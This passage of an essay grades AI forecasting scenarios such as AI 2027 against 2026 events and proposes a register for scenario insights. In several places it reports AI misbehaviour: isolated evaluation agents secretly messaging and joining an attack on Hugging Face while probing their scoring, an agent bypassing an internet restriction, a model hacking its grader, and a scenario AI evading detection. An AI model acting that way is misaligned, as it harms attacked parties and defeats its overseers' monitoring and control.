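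This find has partly held up. Companies that were behind did support a slower pace, but so did companies at the front, and they all had an obvious reason unrelated to their position. If a frightening incident would lead leaders and followers alike to call for a slowdown, their calls are very little evidence of whether falling behind changes a company's mind. The test requires a company that opposed a rule while it was ahead and supported the same rule after it fell behind.

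A leader may also sincerely want a slowdown and still benefit from its design. Someone checking this find should therefore examine the details of each company's proposal to see who would lose most. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, opposed the slowdown, as an equilibrium check would predict for a company that sells chips to everyone in the race.

### AI reasoning that people can read

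Alexander's main claim is that survival may depend on keeping the AIs' reasoning readable. This has not yet been tested, because *AI 2027* has the AIs switch to neuralese in March 2027. The attack on Hugging Face is still relevant, because he was also thinking of what AIs say to each other.

METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR examined the agents' reasoning and how they worked together, and concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

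That kind of conclusion would have been much harder to reach if the agents had communicated in number vectors. But the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Readable messages helped investigators afterwards but did not prevent the attack. A scenario in which companies keep their AIs' messages in English should also specify who or what reads them, how quickly, and whether that reader can stop the agents in time.

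### What chatbots say about themselves

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo expected companies to train chatbots to give consistent, inoffensive answers about their own feelings, and users to find those answers dull. The early part of this story resembles what happened with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so strangely that people still cite it as an example of a chatbot gone wrong. *AI 2027* lists its behavior among the most extreme incidents of 2023 and 2024.

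By December 2026, the argument had gone further than in Kokotajlo's story, where companies only train chatbots not to claim feelings. According to Mowshowitz, the research organisation CAIS published a paper in which it called for the "neutralization" of AIs, to remove any grounds for claiming that they might deserve rights. This would change whatever might make an AI's claim to have feelings true. Mowshowitz saw many negative reactions to the proposal, and he objected that it would make AIs less capable, less well aligned and more hostile.

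This find has proved partly correct. What chatbots say about themselves did become a problem for companies and a subject of serious dispute. There is less support for Kokotajlo's explanation that dissatisfied customers would force companies to give their chatbots more personality, and he now has doubts about it.

### What happened in 2026 that the scenarios left out

*AI 2027* has three entries for 2026, in which OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its programming, China commits itself to catching up, and AI starts to take some jobs. None includes AI agents breaking into another company during a test.

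The scenario does contain many of the elements, though. In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 could probably hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, but doesn't know whether it would want to. In August, American intelligence agencies worry that an AI might escape. The scenario also describes AIs that cheat to succeed at their tasks, and cites a real case in which an OpenAI model hacked the system that graded it. The Hugging Face agents were similarly interested in how they were being scored. But the scenario doesn't combine these elements a year earlier, in an ordinary evaluation of models that were far from superhuman at everything.

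Developers also paused some of their own work. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. In September, after an agent bypassed an internet restriction during training, the company announced a broader pause for its most capable models. By December it had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

In *AI 2027*, the safety team proposes something similar only in September 2027, when it suspects that Agent-4 is working against the company. Opponents reply that a Chinese rival is two months behind. *AI 2027* does consider a developer stopping, since OpenBrain slows down in one of its two endings, but it treats this as a single decision on which the future depends. It leaves out short pauses that would use up only a small part of a company's lead, such as a two-week pause, which is about a sixth of a three-month lead. A writer who runs an equilibrium check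 should therefore consider brief, partial versions of a move that would set the actor back, as well as the full version.

The 2026 entries also leave out AI's effect on mathematics. In late November, Mowshowitz reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI, and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. He later concluded from the news about cryptography that anyone who says AI will only do the things on some list is starting from a bad premise. This also applies to scenarios, which are lists of things AI will do, with dates.

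*AI 2027* was half right about secrecy. In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research. METR found that Anthropic had also trained several models it had not released. But in the scenario, Britain's AI safety institute still does not know about these models in May 2027, because OpenBrain had promised to share models only before releasing them. In 2026, Anthropic showed METR much more than that, although it removed a good deal of the evidence from the public report.

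### How accurate the scenarios were

Forecasters usually grade scenarios by their predictions. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* and concludes that its technical forecasts held up, but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. Kokotajlo correctly expected text predictors to become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents. He also expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

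His most obvious political error was to expect a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which according to Astral Codex Ten had not appeared by 2025. The blog Second Thoughts later quoted one of the authors admitting that AI propaganda had been less effective than feared.

Nardo's explanation is that people can often forecast AI's abilities by extending a trend on a graph, but can't forecast politics that way. If politics, the economy and culture increasingly determine what happens with AI, past success at forecasting technology will count for less. Finds about what companies and governments will do belong to the category with the worse record. But a find can still be useful when the forecast based on it is wrong. The propaganda forecast got the amount wrong, but a government preparing for an election would still have been right to think about propaganda.

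AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of real events with the scenario's. In February 2026, the project calculated that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace during 2025, a rate at which a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July, the project raised the overall figure to about 75 per cent. An outside review from autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, had put the real world only about a month behind the scenario.

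Such figures depend on where the measurement starts. One graded quantity, how much AI speeds up AI research, scored only 17 per cent. The AI Futures Project explained that its original estimate for early 2025 was too high because it did not yet know of a METR study that found AI was slowing programmers down. By late 2025, it estimated that the speedup was about what it had originally thought it was at the start of the year.

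Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI makes research 30 per cent faster and predicts a rise to 50 per cent. Later evidence shows that the true figures were 10 per cent at the start and 30 per cent at the end. The speed-up grew by 20 points, as predicted. But if the forecaster compares the final figure with the original starting estimate, which was also 30 per cent, there seems to have been no progress.

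### The update of November 2026

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) reported that AI's contribution to AI research was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The main evidence was METR's report, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that perhaps 80 per cent of the increase was due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November.

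They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term means AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50 per cent chance before 2029.

Caution is warranted because METR thought the true increase could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic had removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure from the public report, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent.

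The AI Futures Project's forecasts had already moved in both directions within a year. Its December 2025 model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their forecasts changed only slightly in August.

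Such changes are weak evidence of how good the finds were. A reader who judged *AI 2027* by its pace would have marked it down in February and up in November, even though its arguments about lie detectors and hacking were the same in both months.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AGI would arrive shows the same thing, though it was not a scenario. It compared the computing power available for training AI with the amount AGI might need. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that most of her disputed assumptions have held up, and that her report introduced ideas the field now uses, such as "time horizons". But the report's central estimate, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. The report also shows that people can come up with lasting ideas by building a model, without writing a story.

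Some finds, such as Alexander's points about open models and company insiders, depend on how fast AI progresses. If the writer marks these finds, the writer needs to revise only those when the forecasts change.

### Successes are easier to remember

All five finds compared with events here come from interviews or blog posts in which scenario writers chose their own examples, and they naturally chose interesting ones. Nobody has published a full list of the considerations that came up during writing, including those that turned out to be wrong or trivial.

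The effect can be large. Suppose 30 people write scenarios and each notes five apparent finds, making 150. If one in ten comes true by luck, 15 will look like successes. If the writers mention just five of these in interviews, the method will seem impressive even if it is worthless.

Readers add to the selection effect by paying more attention to people whose forecasts were accurate. Sun told Kokotajlo that he had the credibility to write *AI 2027* partly because his earlier forecast had been accurate. If several people had written equally careful scenarios in 2021 and been wrong, few journalists would now be asking them what they learned. The false alarm about propaganda appears in lists of Kokotajlo's forecasting errors, but nobody seems to count it as a failed find.

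Forecasts already have public registers. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which records failures as well as successes, was tracking 12 prominent predictions as of 15 August 2026. Of the five that had been settled, only the prediction that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The site covers the "loudest" predictions, so this 20 per cent success rate doesn't show how good AI forecasts are in general.

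Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also gives a different impression from the ledger, which on its own suggests that people expect too much of AI. He compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of progress and found that most had expected too little, especially superforecasters and the general public. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. The difference shows how strongly a record depends on what its compilers include.

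No comparable register exists for finds. An entry could be short. This is how one might look for Kokotajlo's point about trailing companies:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Find | Companies that fall behind will call for rules that slow the leader |
| Where it came up | An unpublished scenario written at OpenAI |
| Belief recorded beforehand | None available |
| Conditions | One company is clearly ahead, and its rivals know it |
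| Evidence against it | Leaders call for the same rules as readily as followers |
| Next check | 31 December 2027 |
| Verdict so far | Partly borne out |

Writers would have to record every find when they finish a draft, before they know which ones will make good stories, and keep the entries that later look silly. Someone else should judge the finds, since writers can usually think of a reason a failed one was partly right. The AI Futures Project could begin with its list of further work for *AI 2040*, adding to each item a date for checking it and what the team believed before writing the scenario.
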